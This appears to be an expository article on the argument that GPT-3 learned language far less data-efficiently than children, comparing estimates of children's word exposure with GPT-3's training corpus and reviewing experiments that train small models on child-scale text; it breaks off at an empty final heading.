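# GPT-3's Data Inefficiency Compared with Child Language Learning, and What It Says About Humanlike Learning

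## The argument and where it came from

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced it in May 2020 after training it on about 300 billion units of text. A child learns to speak from perhaps 100 million words, and possibly far fewer. Since 2020, some linguists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have taken this difference as evidence that GPT-3 did not learn language, or generalise from what it had learned, in the way people do. Some of them have gone on to doubt that similar systems are near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary.

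### GPT-3 and the vocabulary of the debate

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with its input. The largest comparable model before it had 17 billion. GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on come to roughly 225 billion words.

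All of that text went into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. At each position t, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, given the tokens before it. The penalty is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole corpus. Nobody labels the text or corrects the model's grammar during pretraining.

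Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a pretrained model to do a particular task, such as judging whether a film review was favourable, usually had to fine-tune it. This meant training it further, and so changing its weights, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged. They put the task into the prompt as an instruction in plain English, often with worked examples (typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit), and the model continued the text. They called this in-context learning, and the paper drew attention because of the scores GPT-3 reached with it on many standard tests.

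Data efficiency, which many researchers call sample efficiency, is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. For a model like GPT-3 the term can have two meanings, and much of the later disagreement comes from people using different ones. Efficiency from scratch counts all the data used from an untrained start, including pretraining, while efficiency on a new task counts only the examples that an already trained learner needs for something new. The complaint that GPT-3 learns less efficiently than children concerns efficiency from scratch. Researchers usually measure this with the data gap, the ratio between the number of words used to train the model and the number a child has heard by a stated age.

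### Linzen's complaint about benchmarks

The best-known source of the comparison is Tal Linzen's position paper *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, which appeared on 3 May 2020, a few weeks before GPT-3, and discussed other models. Linzen, then a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, asked whether the field was getting any closer to a model that learns language as efficiently as people do and extends it to new cases as they do. Others had already compared the size of training corpora with the amount of language a person hears, and part of Linzen's paper answers an objection to that comparison.

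His examples were BERT and T5, two Google models. T5 had just scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, more than 20 percentage points above BERT's result of a few months before. Untrained human annotators scored 89.8%. Linzen attributed little of the improvement to new ideas, since both models were transformers (the network design that GPT-3 also uses) with similar training objectives and differed mainly in scale. He then estimated how many words each of the recent leading models had been trained on, since the papers often gave only a file size. If an English word averages 4.7 characters plus a space, T5's 750 gigabytes come to about 130 billion words. BERT used 3.3 billion words in October 2018, XLNet 13 billion in June 2019 and RoBERTa 28 billion a month later. By October 2019, when T5 appeared, the amount of training text had grown about fortyfold in a year.

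He compared T5's 130 billion with the number of words a person can expect to encounter before adulthood, which he put at fewer than 100 million. Elsewhere in the paper he uses 50 million. The data gap for T5 is therefore a factor of at least 1,300 using the first figure and 2,600 using the second.

Linzen objected to how leaderboards such as SuperGLUE's ranked models, not to engineers training on as much text as they could find. The leaderboards listed models by final score, regardless of how much pretraining data each had used, so they compared mixtures of architecture, corpus and computing budget. A model that learned a great deal from a few dozen million words would have ranked well below T5, and nothing in the table would have shown that it was the better learner in the sense he cared about.

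The other half of the paper concerns what models learn from their data. Its central idea is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both. One of the tasks on these leaderboards is to say whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Researchers built the data by paying people to write contradictions of given sentences, and many of these writers just inserted "not". The resulting data fit both the rule that a contradiction is a sentence that cannot be true together with the first and the rule that it is a sentence containing "not". Neural networks learned the second rule, which fails on the pair "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", because the second sentence contains "not" but follows from the first.

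BERT did something similar with word order. After fine-tuning, it scored well on held-out examples from the same source, but on sentences that researchers had built to test grammar, it tended to conclude that if the detective followed the suspect, the suspect followed the detective. Its performance on these sentences varied between runs, depending on the random starting weights of its final layer and the order of the training examples, and it improved with extra training examples about word order. Linzen took this to mean that BERT had no strong bias towards syntax. He thought people would start by assuming that syntax matters and would be hard to persuade otherwise. He attributed their biases to some combination of what they are born with and experience with many kinds of problem.

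He wanted a second set of rankings beside the existing ones. Every model would train on the same corpus, with further rankings for models trained on smaller and smaller portions, some under 100 million words. One ranking could use CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of adults speaking to young children. Researchers would train and test models separately in several languages, so that nobody tuned an architecture to English alone. Experts would write the test items, and no one would fine-tune on them. He also wanted the rankings to favour models that, like people, can take up a task with minimal instruction. Researchers eventually adopted the proposal for small corpora in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest whose entrants train a language model on 100 million words or less (Wilcox et al., 2025).

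### What OpenAI conceded

GPT-3 came out later the same month. It was a large advance on Linzen's last criterion, since it could attempt a new task from an instruction and a handful of examples. But it was further than T5 from meeting his first, because it was pretrained on roughly 225 billion words, compared with T5's 130 billion.

Brown and colleagues cited the paper. Among the limitations of their work they list "poor sample efficiency during pre-training", which they describe as common to language models in general. They write that GPT-3 had moved closer to people in how few examples it needs when it is used, but that it "still sees much more text during pre-training than a human sees" in a lifetime. They call improving this an important direction for future work, and suggest that improvement might come from better algorithms or from grounding. Grounding connects words to things that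 a learner perceives and does, which would supply information that text lacks.

OpenAI acknowledged the data gap and counted it as a defect. The researchers did not say in that passage that the gap makes GPT-3 generalise differently from people. In the same part of the paper, they predicted that scaling up pure text prediction "is likely to hit limits", but for other reasons: the training objective weights every token equally, useful systems may need to take goal-directed actions as well as predict, and the model has no experience of the physical world.

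### The argument step by step

Its proponents seldom write the argument out in full. Applied to GPT-3, it goes like this:

1. A child learns a language from about 100 million words or fewer.
2. GPT-3 needed thousands of times more.
3. The comparison is like for like: the words a child hears and the words in a training corpus are the same kind of input, and neither learner has a large hidden advantage.
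4. A learner that needs far more data than a person generalises differently from a person.
5. So GPT-3's learning was not humanlike.

Some people then take a further step:

6. A system that learns in this way is not close to AGI.

Linzen asserted premise 1 outright. He asserted premise 2 only in part, saying that T5 had received that much text but leaving open whether it needed it. "For all we know", he wrote, massive transformers may work well only with orders of magnitude more data than a person gets, and if so the field might be exploring in a direction that has nothing to do with human efficiency. The GPT-3 paper could not settle this either. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Because they varied the size of the network but not the amount of text, their experiments do not show how much of GPT-3's ability would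 have survived on a thousandth of the data. The claim in premise 2 that the model needed that much text is an inference from the fact that it received it, and checking that inference takes experiments with smaller corpora.

Linzen defended premise 3 without claiming to have proved it. One objection is that comparing word counts is meaningless because children also see the world and act in it. Linzen agreed that they do, but thought it unclear whether any plausible amount of non-linguistic input could make up the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He proposed training models on images together with text and measuring how far that helped. His own account of human learning also supports another objection, because if part of a person's inductive bias is innate, a count of words heard since birth leaves out whatever evolution contributed.

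The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the premise people most often attribute to Linzen without warrant. He held that current systems needed far more data than people and generalised unlike people, and he thought weak inductive biases lay behind both. But he based the second claim on separate evidence from tests of negation and word order, not on the first claim, and he would have had that evidence whatever the size of BERT's corpus. This matters because premise 4 is a general rule, so a single learner that took in a vast amount of text and then generalised as people do would refute it. Direct tests of how a model generalises do not depend on that rule, but they have to be run on the model in question, and his results were for BERT. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 did little better than chance on one hard set of questions that ask whether one sentence implies another. That shows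 a weakness in the same area, but near-chance answers do not show which way of generalising the model tends to use.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "humanlike" includes learning from as little data as a person does, the first three premises establish the conclusion without premise 4, and it adds little to what OpenAI had already conceded. The conclusion is interesting only if "humanlike" refers to what the learner ends up with, meaning which sentences it accepts and how it handles new cases. Premise 4 connects the two senses, and it helps to check which one a writer means before agreeing or disagreeing.

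### Who took the further step

Researchers soon applied the argument to GPT-3. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large pretrained models, says GPT-3 was trained on three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times) more data than most people will ever hear or read. The report draws no firm conclusion from this, noting that grounding is one obvious difference between the two kinds of learner and that the models are not blank slates either. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, does draw a conclusion from the quantity of data. One of its section headings says that "unconstrained" learning from big data "is Not Human". The section opens with the example of the American law school entrance test, on which GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, outscored about 88% of human candidates.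 The young adults who pass the test have read nowhere near as much text as GPT-4 was trained on.

Vicki Boykis also gave an everyday version of the argument in her newsletter, Normcore Tech, during the GPT-3 discussions. While watching *Moana*, her small daughter worked out that the wave was friendly and wanted to talk to the heroine, though nobody had explained the ocean or friendship to her.

Step 6 is absent from Linzen's paper. He was writing about imitating human linguistic ability, granted that the big models had considerable value in applications, and made no forecast about general AI. Others did extend the argument to general AI, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, who made a version of it in 2022. The university teaching page *AI Learning Efficiency* says the method behind large language models is "fundamentally incompatible" with learning a language from mere millions of tokens,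 whereas Linzen only left that possibility open. It adds that a system that can't learn would by definition have narrow intelligence. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, also starts from sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. Both arguments depend heavily on their definitions. Someone who judges a system's intelligence by what it can do once trained, regardless of how it learned, can accept every word count in the argument and still reject step 6.

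Many people rejected the argument at the time. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as a sign that neural networks generalise better with more data and computation, which made the large corpus the route to general ability. In the LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 already sample efficient*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether neural networks were as data-hungry as people commonly said. He wanted to know whether a name had to appear closer to ten or ten thousand times in the training text before GPT-3 could identify the person.

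## How many words a child hears and how many GPT-3 read

The first two premises are that a child learns a language from about 100 million words or fewer and that GPT-3 needed thousands of times more. Nobody has recorded everything one child hears from birth to adulthood, so every figure for a whole childhood is an estimate scaled up from a sample, sometimes a very small one. Researchers also disagree about which words to count.

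### Recording what children hear

Betty Hart and Todd Risley produced the best-known early figures in 1995. They recorded 42 American families for an hour a month over about three years, 1,300 hours in all, and counted the words addressed to the child. They estimated that by age four, children of professional parents had heard three times as many words as children in families on welfare, a difference of 30 million. Linzen's figure of around 3 million words a year for poorer Western families comes from this study.

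Later researchers doubted the size of the difference. The poorest group had only six children. Hart and Risley recorded each family for only one hour a month, and having an observer in the room may have made some parents talk more. They also tended to record in the early evening, when families talk a lot, and scaled that hour up to a 14-hour day.

All-day recorders get around several of these problems. The most widely used system, LENA, has a small recorder in the front pocket of a child's clothes and software that sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, the child's own voice, television and silence. The software estimates the number of words from the consonants and vowels in the adult speech, without identifying individual words. When people transcribed 70 hours of the same recordings by hand, the software's total was only 2% below theirs.

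LENA's reference values come from 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children between two months and four years old, from 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area. The average child was within earshot of roughly 12,300 adult words a day, or about 4.5 million a year. After the first five months, the number did not rise with age. Children of mothers with college degrees heard more, but the difference between the most and least educated groups came to about 4 million words by age four. A difference of 30 million appeared only between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%. The size of this gap matters to people who design programmes for poor families, but it has little effect on the comparison with GPT-3, since 30 million words is about one part in 7,500 of the 225 billion words GPT-3 was trained on.

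LENA leaves out overlapping speech and words from televisions and other devices, as *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* explains. In Mandarin, its correlation with human counts was 0.73, which is good but far from exact. It counts only adults' words, so a child with talkative older siblings hears more than the figure suggests. It also can't separate speech meant for the child from speech the child overhears.

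The densest record of a single child is described in *Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (2015). Roy, Frank and colleagues recorded sound and video in every room of the home of one boy, the son of an MIT professor. From when he was 9 months old until he was 24 months old, they recorded about ten hours a day, roughly 70% of his waking time. Human transcribers, assisted by software, transcribed nearly 90% of the recordings, producing about 8 million words over the 15 months. This total includes the boy's own words but leaves out speech that was not recorded or transcribed. Adjusting for the missing speech (8 million ÷ 0.7 ÷ 0.9) gives nearly 13 million words, or about 850,000 a month, which is too high if the missing hours were quieter. The monthly figure is around twice the Denver average, and the boy's vocabulary was about average for his age.

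### Children whom adults rarely address

Most of this evidence comes from American homes. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, used a different method to study the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Anthropologists had spent two or three hours at a time with clusters of households in six villages, noting every half hour what each person was doing. Because they were studying behaviour in general, neither they nor the families had much reason to exaggerate how much people talked. Somebody was speaking to the infant in 18 of the 1,546 observations of infants under one, which works out to 0.7 minutes per daylight hour. The rate stayed below one minute per hour until age four.

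The method measures time, so estimating a word count requires assuming a speaking rate. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, 0.7 minutes an hour over a twelve-hour day comes to a little under half a million words a year, about a tenth of the Denver figure. But the Tsimane figure covers only one-to-one speech, excluding remarks to a group of children, while the Denver figure covers everything adults say nearby. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition in children* (2017), a release from the French research agency CNRS, Tsimane children have eight people around them on average, and the conversations they hear take up about ten minutes an hour.

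Linzen cites the same study for the claim that the Tsimane spend about 15 times less time per hour talking to their children than highly educated American families do. The ratio probably overstates the difference, because the American study behind it counted a five-second stretch if the caregiver vocalised at any point, whereas the Bolivian observers recorded only what was happening at the instant they looked. Other studies that used the same method for both of the populations they compared also found large differences in directed speech. One, which Cristia and colleagues summarise, found that 14-month-olds in Chicago had eleven times as many utterances addressed to them as 13-month-old Mayan children. The ratio falls to about three and a half when overheard utterances are included.

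So it matters whether overheard speech counts. Several studies have found that speech addressed to a child predicts vocabulary better than speech the child overhears, which is a reason to leave overheard speech out. But *Beyond adult speech* cites evidence that what children overhear from other children predicts the words they produce better than what adults say to them or around them. LENA's adult count leaves out speech from other children, who supply about 38% of the speech addressed to Tsimane children under three. *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population* (Scaff, Casillas and colleagues, 2024) later compared several definitions of input, using all-day recordings of 24 Tsimane children between six months and nearly five years old.

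It seems fairer to compare GPT-3's training text with all speech within a child's earshot, because that text was not addressed to GPT-3 either. The wider count also makes the gap smaller, so a critic who uses it can't be accused of biasing the comparison against GPT-3.

### Where 100 million comes from

Linzen gives "fewer than 100 million" words before adulthood, citing the MIT boy, the Hart and Risley figure and the Tsimane study, but he doesn't show a calculation. At the MIT boy's rate of 8 million words in 15 months, a child would reach about 115 million by age 18. At 3 million words a year, the total would be 54 million, close to the 50 million Linzen uses elsewhere. A round 100 million is a reasonable summary of that range, though perhaps slightly low for the most talkative homes.

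Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) reach the same number in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. They start from LENA data showing that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. Up to age 12, the beginning of adolescence, that gives 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million. The challenge's smaller budget of 10 million words corresponds to the first two to five years of life.

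This calculation assumes that a 12-year-old hears words at the same rate as a toddler, but the recordings behind it stop at age four. It also leaves out reading, which adds a great many words for some children. Both probably make the estimate too low for an older child who reads. That doesn't weaken the argument much, because children speak fluently well before 12, and the average Denver child would have heard only about 22 million words by age five.

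Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who had worked on the recordings of the MIT boy, estimated upper and lower limits instead of a typical value in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). His upper limit for speech is a million words a month, a little above the scaled-up figure for that boy. At that rate, a child hears 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by age 20. He then supposes that a keen reader finishes two or three 100,000-word books a week for 10 to 15 years, which adds roughly 10 million words a year. The total for a literate 20-year-old could reach 400 million. His lower limit is 100,000 words a month, for children in homes with little talk. Such a child hears about 6 million words by age five and, if reading adds nothing, about 30 million by age 20. Frank points out that even these children can learn the rules of a new board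 game at school.

### What GPT-3 was trained on

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, but people often cite 499 billion, the total size of the five text collections that Brown and colleagues assembled. The largest, at 410 billion tokens, was a filtered selection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The others were a set of pages that people had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. The researchers drew more heavily on the sources they considered better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl selection.

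The 300 billion tokens therefore include repeats. Based on the number of passes through each collection, GPT-3 processed about 238 billion distinct tokens, or a little under 180 billion words. The BabyLM organisers don't count a second pass over the same text as additional text, so by their rule the 180 billion figure is the right one. Most comparisons use a figure closer to 225 billion words, which counts every token processed. The difference is about a fifth and doesn't affect any conclusion here.

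Two larger errors inflate the count of GPT-3's training data. Frank gives it as 500 billion tokens, which is the size of the whole collection and not the amount used. Other writers treat tokens as words, which inflates the count by a third. Together, the two mistakes turn 225 billion words into 500 billion, and Steven Pinker's "half a trillion words" seems to come from them. Frank concludes that large language models receive at least three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) more words than even the most literate adults. For GPT-3, dividing 500 billion by 400 million gives a factor of 1,250, but the corrected figure gives about 560. His larger point still easily holds, but GPT-3 did not receive "thousands of times" as many words as every person.

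### The ratio

For GPT-3 the data gap is

(300 billion × 0.75) ÷ W = 225 billion ÷ W,

where W is the number of words a person has heard or read by a given age. The estimates above give these values:

| Person | Words heard or read | Data gap for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Literate 20-year-old, Frank's upper limit | 400 million | about 560 |
| 20-year-old, upper limit for speech alone | 200 million | about 1,100 |
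| The BabyLM budget, to age 12 | 100 million | 2,250 |
| Five-year-old, Frank's upper limit | 60 million | 3,750 |
| 20-year-old, Frank's lower limit | 30 million | 7,500 |
| Five-year-old, Denver average | 22 million | about 10,000 |
| Five-year-old, Frank's lower limit | 6 million | 37,500 |

The largest gap in the table is 67 times the smallest, and the whole difference comes from the choice of age and household. A writer can therefore correctly say that GPT-3 read several hundred times or tens of thousands of times as many words as a child hears, so the figure means little without the child's age. Counting only the speech addressed to a Tsimane child would make the largest gap even larger.

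The right age to use depends on which ability is being compared. GPT-3 can produce a passable news article, which no five-year-old can do, so a literate adult is the better match for that ability, and the gap in word counts is then at its smallest. A young child is the better match for the basic grammar of everyday speech. Comparing GPT-3's full range of abilities with the input of a five-year-old gives the largest ratio, but it is the least fair comparison.

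Even someone who listened to 150 words a minute, without a pause, for 16 hours a day from birth to age 20 would hear only about a billion words, and GPT-3 read more than 200 times as many. Errors in the home recordings are also far too small to close the gap. For a five-year-old, the estimates of children's input would have to be too low by a factor of thousands, and Frank's upper and lower limits for that age are only a factor of ten apart. Premise 1 has less room for error because it sets a ceiling of about 100 million words. Even so, the average Denver child's total by age five would have to be nearly five times the estimate to reach that ceiling, and Frank's upper limit for the same age is 60 million.

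The evidence therefore supports premise 1 for children. If anything, 100 million words is too high an estimate, which would understate the gap between children and the models. The part of premise 2 about how much text GPT-3 received is also sound, except that "thousands of times" should be "hundreds of times" for a well-read adult.

### Later models

GPT-3's training set is small by current standards. Frank gives about a trillion tokens for Chinchilla, which DeepMind released in 2022, and cites a leak that put another company's model at 3.6 trillion. The second figure is about 2.7 trillion words, or 27,000 times the BabyLM budget. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the best recent figures come from developers who publish their models' weights. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had pretrained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per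 token, that would be 27 trillion words, 270,000 times the BabyLM budget and 120 times what GPT-3 had. The conversion is rough because it holds for English, and the Qwen3 text covers 119 languages as well as computer code. Part of the increase since 2020 therefore goes toward abilities that no child has.

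## Which language abilities come with how much text

GPT-3 received far more words than any child hears, but premise 2 is the stronger claim that it needed that many. "Learning a language" includes several abilities: telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, knowing what words mean, knowing about the world the words describe, and performing a new task from an instruction. A model might acquire one of these from a child's quantity of text and another only from billions of words. To find out, researchers train similar models on different amounts of text and test each ability separately.

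### The learning curve

A model's error is the penalty that pretraining lowers, averaged over text the model has not seen. When researchers train the same model on more and more text, the error usually falls along a smooth curve:

L = E + B/D^β

Here L is the error, D is the amount of text, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited text. Some of E comes from the unpredictability of language itself, since nobody can be sure how another person's sentence will continue, and some comes from the limited size of the model. The positive constant B sets how much error a shortage of text adds, and the positive exponent β sets how quickly that extra error shrinks as D grows. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a longer version with a separate term, A/N^α, for the number of parameters N, so that E contains only the unpredictability.

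Adding text reduces only the term B/D^β. Ten times as much text multiplies this term by 10^−β, so each tenfold increase removes the same share, 1 − 10^−β, of the remaining removable error. The amount removed gets smaller each time, so developers need much more text for each further improvement.

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), estimated β at 0.285, which means a tenfold increase in training text removes about 48% of the removable error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated 0.366, which gives 57%. If the formula held over the 2,250-fold gap between 100 million words and GPT-3's training text, 6% to 11% of the removable error would remain.

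The formula may not hold for such small amounts of text. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models of two sizes on between 25,000 and 3.2 million words of speech recorded in children's homes. For both sizes, the formula failed criteria they had set before looking at the results, though they add that a different training procedure might have given a different answer. The formula fits closely on larger corpora, but a newer one predicts unseen training runs more accurately in most of the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026).

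Even a perfect fit would not settle premise 2, because L is an average over all tokens. A model can get better at predicting town names while its grammar stays the same, and the curve will still show steady improvement.

### Abilities that level off and abilities that keep rising

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) measured several abilities separately in versions of RoBERTa, one of the models on Linzen's list. RoBERTa learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-3 sees only the words before. Twelve versions were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The researchers compared these with the public RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words, and with three untrained networks.

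Two of their five tests used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, without changing the network, to predict something such as a word's part of speech. If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, the trained network must encode something relevant. One test measured the probes' accuracy and the other measured how many bits it took to extract the information, and the two gave similar curves. The third test was BLiMP, the usual minimal-pair test, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The fourth was LAMA, which has more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements, many of them about facts such as where somebody was born. For the fifth, they fine-tuned the models on five of the SuperGLUE tasks.

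They then fitted a curve to each set of scores, running from the untrained score up to an estimated ceiling.

| Ability | Test | Where most of the gain came |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and sentence structure | Probes | 90% of the gain by about 10 million words |
| Relations of meaning within a sentence | Probes | Mostly before 100 million words, with a slight rise afterwards |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | BLiMP | Between 1 million and 100 million words |
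| Facts | LAMA | After 100 million words, with many tasks still rising at 30 billion |
| Pronouns that take common sense to interpret | Probes | Between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
| Language-understanding tasks | SuperGLUE | Fastest above 1 billion words, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

The pronoun test uses sentences like "the jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", where "it" could grammatically refer to either object and only knowledge of jugs and cupboards shows which one is meant. The results were noisy, and the dataset was smaller than the others. But scores on one part of LAMA, which also tests common sense, jumped between 1 billion and 30 billion words as well.

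Some parts of grammar took much more text to learn than others. The models learned most of what they would learn about agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, as their training text grew from 1 million to 10 million words. Constructions in which a question word is far from the verb it belongs to took up to 100 million. Even with 30 billion words, RoBERTa did not learn that "nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine and "nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd. The models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 percentage points of people on BLiMP, and the public RoBERTa, trained on 300 times as much text, scored only 6 points higher.

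This is an early result, and the models were small. RoBERTa had about 125 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 1,400 times as many. The public version of RoBERTa had also trained on news and web pages, so the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changed the kind of text as well as the amount. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the team that built T5 had found that about 500 million tokens could do as well as 34 billion on tasks like those in SuperGLUE. But the T5 models all processed the same total amount of text, so the ones with less text reread it many times, whereas the small RoBERTas stopped training when their error on held-out text stopped improving. T5 also differed in design and size. So the need for billions of words on SuperGLUE may partly reflect how the RoBERTas were trained.

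The grammar result has more support. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jennifer Hu and others in which GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, trained on 42 million words, did roughly as well on a grammar test as a similar model trained on 100 times more.

### Models trained on what children hear

The small RoBERTas learned from encyclopedia articles and books. Children hear short sentences, many of them questions, and it is not obvious whether grammar is easier or harder to learn from this kind of speech.

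Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained BabyBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with about a fifteenth of the parameters, on 5 million words from CHILDES of speech addressed to American children between one and six. They tested it on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs they wrote to cover 13 grammatical phenomena with a small vocabulary suited to child-directed speech. BabyBERTa scored 80.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The public RoBERTa, trained on 6,000 times as many words, scored 81.0%.

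That near-tie is less impressive than it looks. The 80.5% came from the best of three training runs, and the average over ten was 77.9%. The scoring method also favoured BabyBERTa. In ordinary RoBERTa training, about a tenth of the words the network must predict stay visible, so it can get them right by copying. When Huebner and colleagues stopped leaving these words visible, accuracy on whole sentences rose from 56.4% to 80.5%. They also tried a scoring method that hides one word of the test sentence at a time, and there the training change made almost no difference (78.0% against 77.6%). The change had therefore mostly made existing knowledge easier to detect. On this second measure, RoBERTa scored 90.2%, 12 points above BabyBERTa.

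Even so, a model that scores 78% has learned a lot from about as many words as an average Denver child hears in 13 months. The comparison with a child still favors the model in one respect, because each sentence appeared ten times with different words hidden, so the network processed 50 million words in all. It also stayed at chance on several phenomena, including words like "ever" that need a negative context.

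Huebner and colleagues found some evidence that child-directed speech is good training material. With corpora of similar size and equal amounts of training, BabyBERTa averaged 77.2% when trained on speech to children, 79.0% on news articles simplified for schoolchildren and 73.0% on Wikipedia. Models trained on the speech first and the news second reached 80.3%, compared with 74.3% in the reverse order.

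Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, reached a different conclusion with larger corpora. If children learn quickly because adults' speech to them is especially instructive, a model should also learn more from that speech. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on five corpora of about 29 million words each, holding back 15% for checking. They then tested it on Zorro and on word meaning. The word-meaning test correlates the model's ratings of how similar two words are with people's ratings, and a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

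| Training text for GPT-2 | Grammar (Zorro) | Word meaning (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Invented conversations with children, written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| A mixture including speech, children's stories and Wikipedia | 82.9% | 0.42 |

CHILDES was no better than Wikipedia for grammar and was the worst of the five datasets for word meaning. When the researchers repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, CHILDES was the worst for both. Presenting the conversations in order of the child's age gave 75.6% on Zorro, compared with 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation slightly lowered the CHILDES scores.

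The disagreement with BabyBERTa over order may come from the training texts. About 90% of the English CHILDES conversations are with children aged two to five, so the start and end of the sequence differ little, whereas Huebner and colleagues went from toddlers' speech to news for schoolchildren. That can't be the whole explanation, because the invented conversations ran from age 2 to age 15 and their order made little difference either. The invented conversations also complicate the comparison with children, because GPT-4, which wrote them, was itself trained on an enormous corpus.

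Feng and colleagues interpret their results as support for the hypothesis that children learn more efficiently from data, rather than getting better data. The experiments are evidence against the wording and order of adults' speech as the explanation for children's advantage. They can't rule out everything else in a child's data, because transcripts leave out tone of voice, gestures and whatever the speaker is pointing at.

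CHILDES pools speech to many children from studies with different methods, so none of these models learned from one child's surroundings. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used recordings from cameras worn by children in 20 English-speaking families, made when the children were between 6 and 36 months old. Automatic transcription produced about 2.8 million tokens in total, ranging from about 1,000 to 725,000 per family. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of a newer design on each family's transcripts and on all the families' transcripts combined.

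Grammar improved with more data, even at this scale. The larger GPT-2 averaged 55.2% on Zorro, a grammar test, when trained on a single family's transcripts (142,000 tokens on average), and 67.1% when trained on all 20 families' transcripts together. Its correlation on word meaning rose from 0.05 to 0.15. It scored 50.5%, barely above chance, on a test of whether a model infers that a new kind of thing has the properties of its category. Every model stayed at 50% on EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell plausible everyday situations from implausible ones, but EWoK scores rose when models trained on 10 million to 200 million tokens of the invented conversations.

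GPT-2 models of the same size scored 55% when trained on a fraction of a year's speech, 67% on a few million tokens and 78% on CHILDES, a gain of roughly ten points for each tenfold increase in text. That rate is approximate because the corpora and the exact test items differ between the two studies. Scores also differed by several points between models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families.

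The same study compared the models with the children's vocabularies, as reported by their parents. Words that a model predicted well tended to be words children learn early. But none of the models was better than a simple count of how common a word is at predicting the age at which children learn it.

In October 2026, Feng and Frank used a larger release of these recordings, about 4.67 million words. They trained a separate GPT-2 on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes, repeating the experiment nine times per child with different samples and starting weights. Every child's model predicted new speech from its own home better than speech from the others, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of words that were absent from a model's training data, which probably include names and household expressions. A 5-gram model, which only counts short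 runs of words, produced much the same pattern of similarity between homes. The GPT-2 models had mostly adapted to each home's vocabulary, and their Zorro scores varied little from child to child.

The researchers then kept the total at 100,000 words and drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Models trained on data from more children were better at predicting speech pooled from all the homes, by roughly a third of a bit per word between 1 child and 18, but showed no clear change in grammar. Repeating the experiment with 250,000 words gave weak hints of a grammatical benefit. The 5-gram model, which relies on counts of short word sequences, also predicted new speech better than GPT-2 until the training text reached between 400,000 and 1.6 million words, depending on the training settings.

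The new recordings also suggest that the best text for grammar is not always the best for word meaning. When trained on 800,000 to 3.2 million words, the larger GPT-2 scored about 4.5 points higher on Zorro after real speech than after invented conversations, but somewhat lower on word meaning. Word-meaning scores at this scale are unreliable, however. In the 2024 and March 2026 experiments, the reported score came from whichever of the network's layers did best on the test, and even an untrained network scores slightly above zero that way.

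### What the extra text was for

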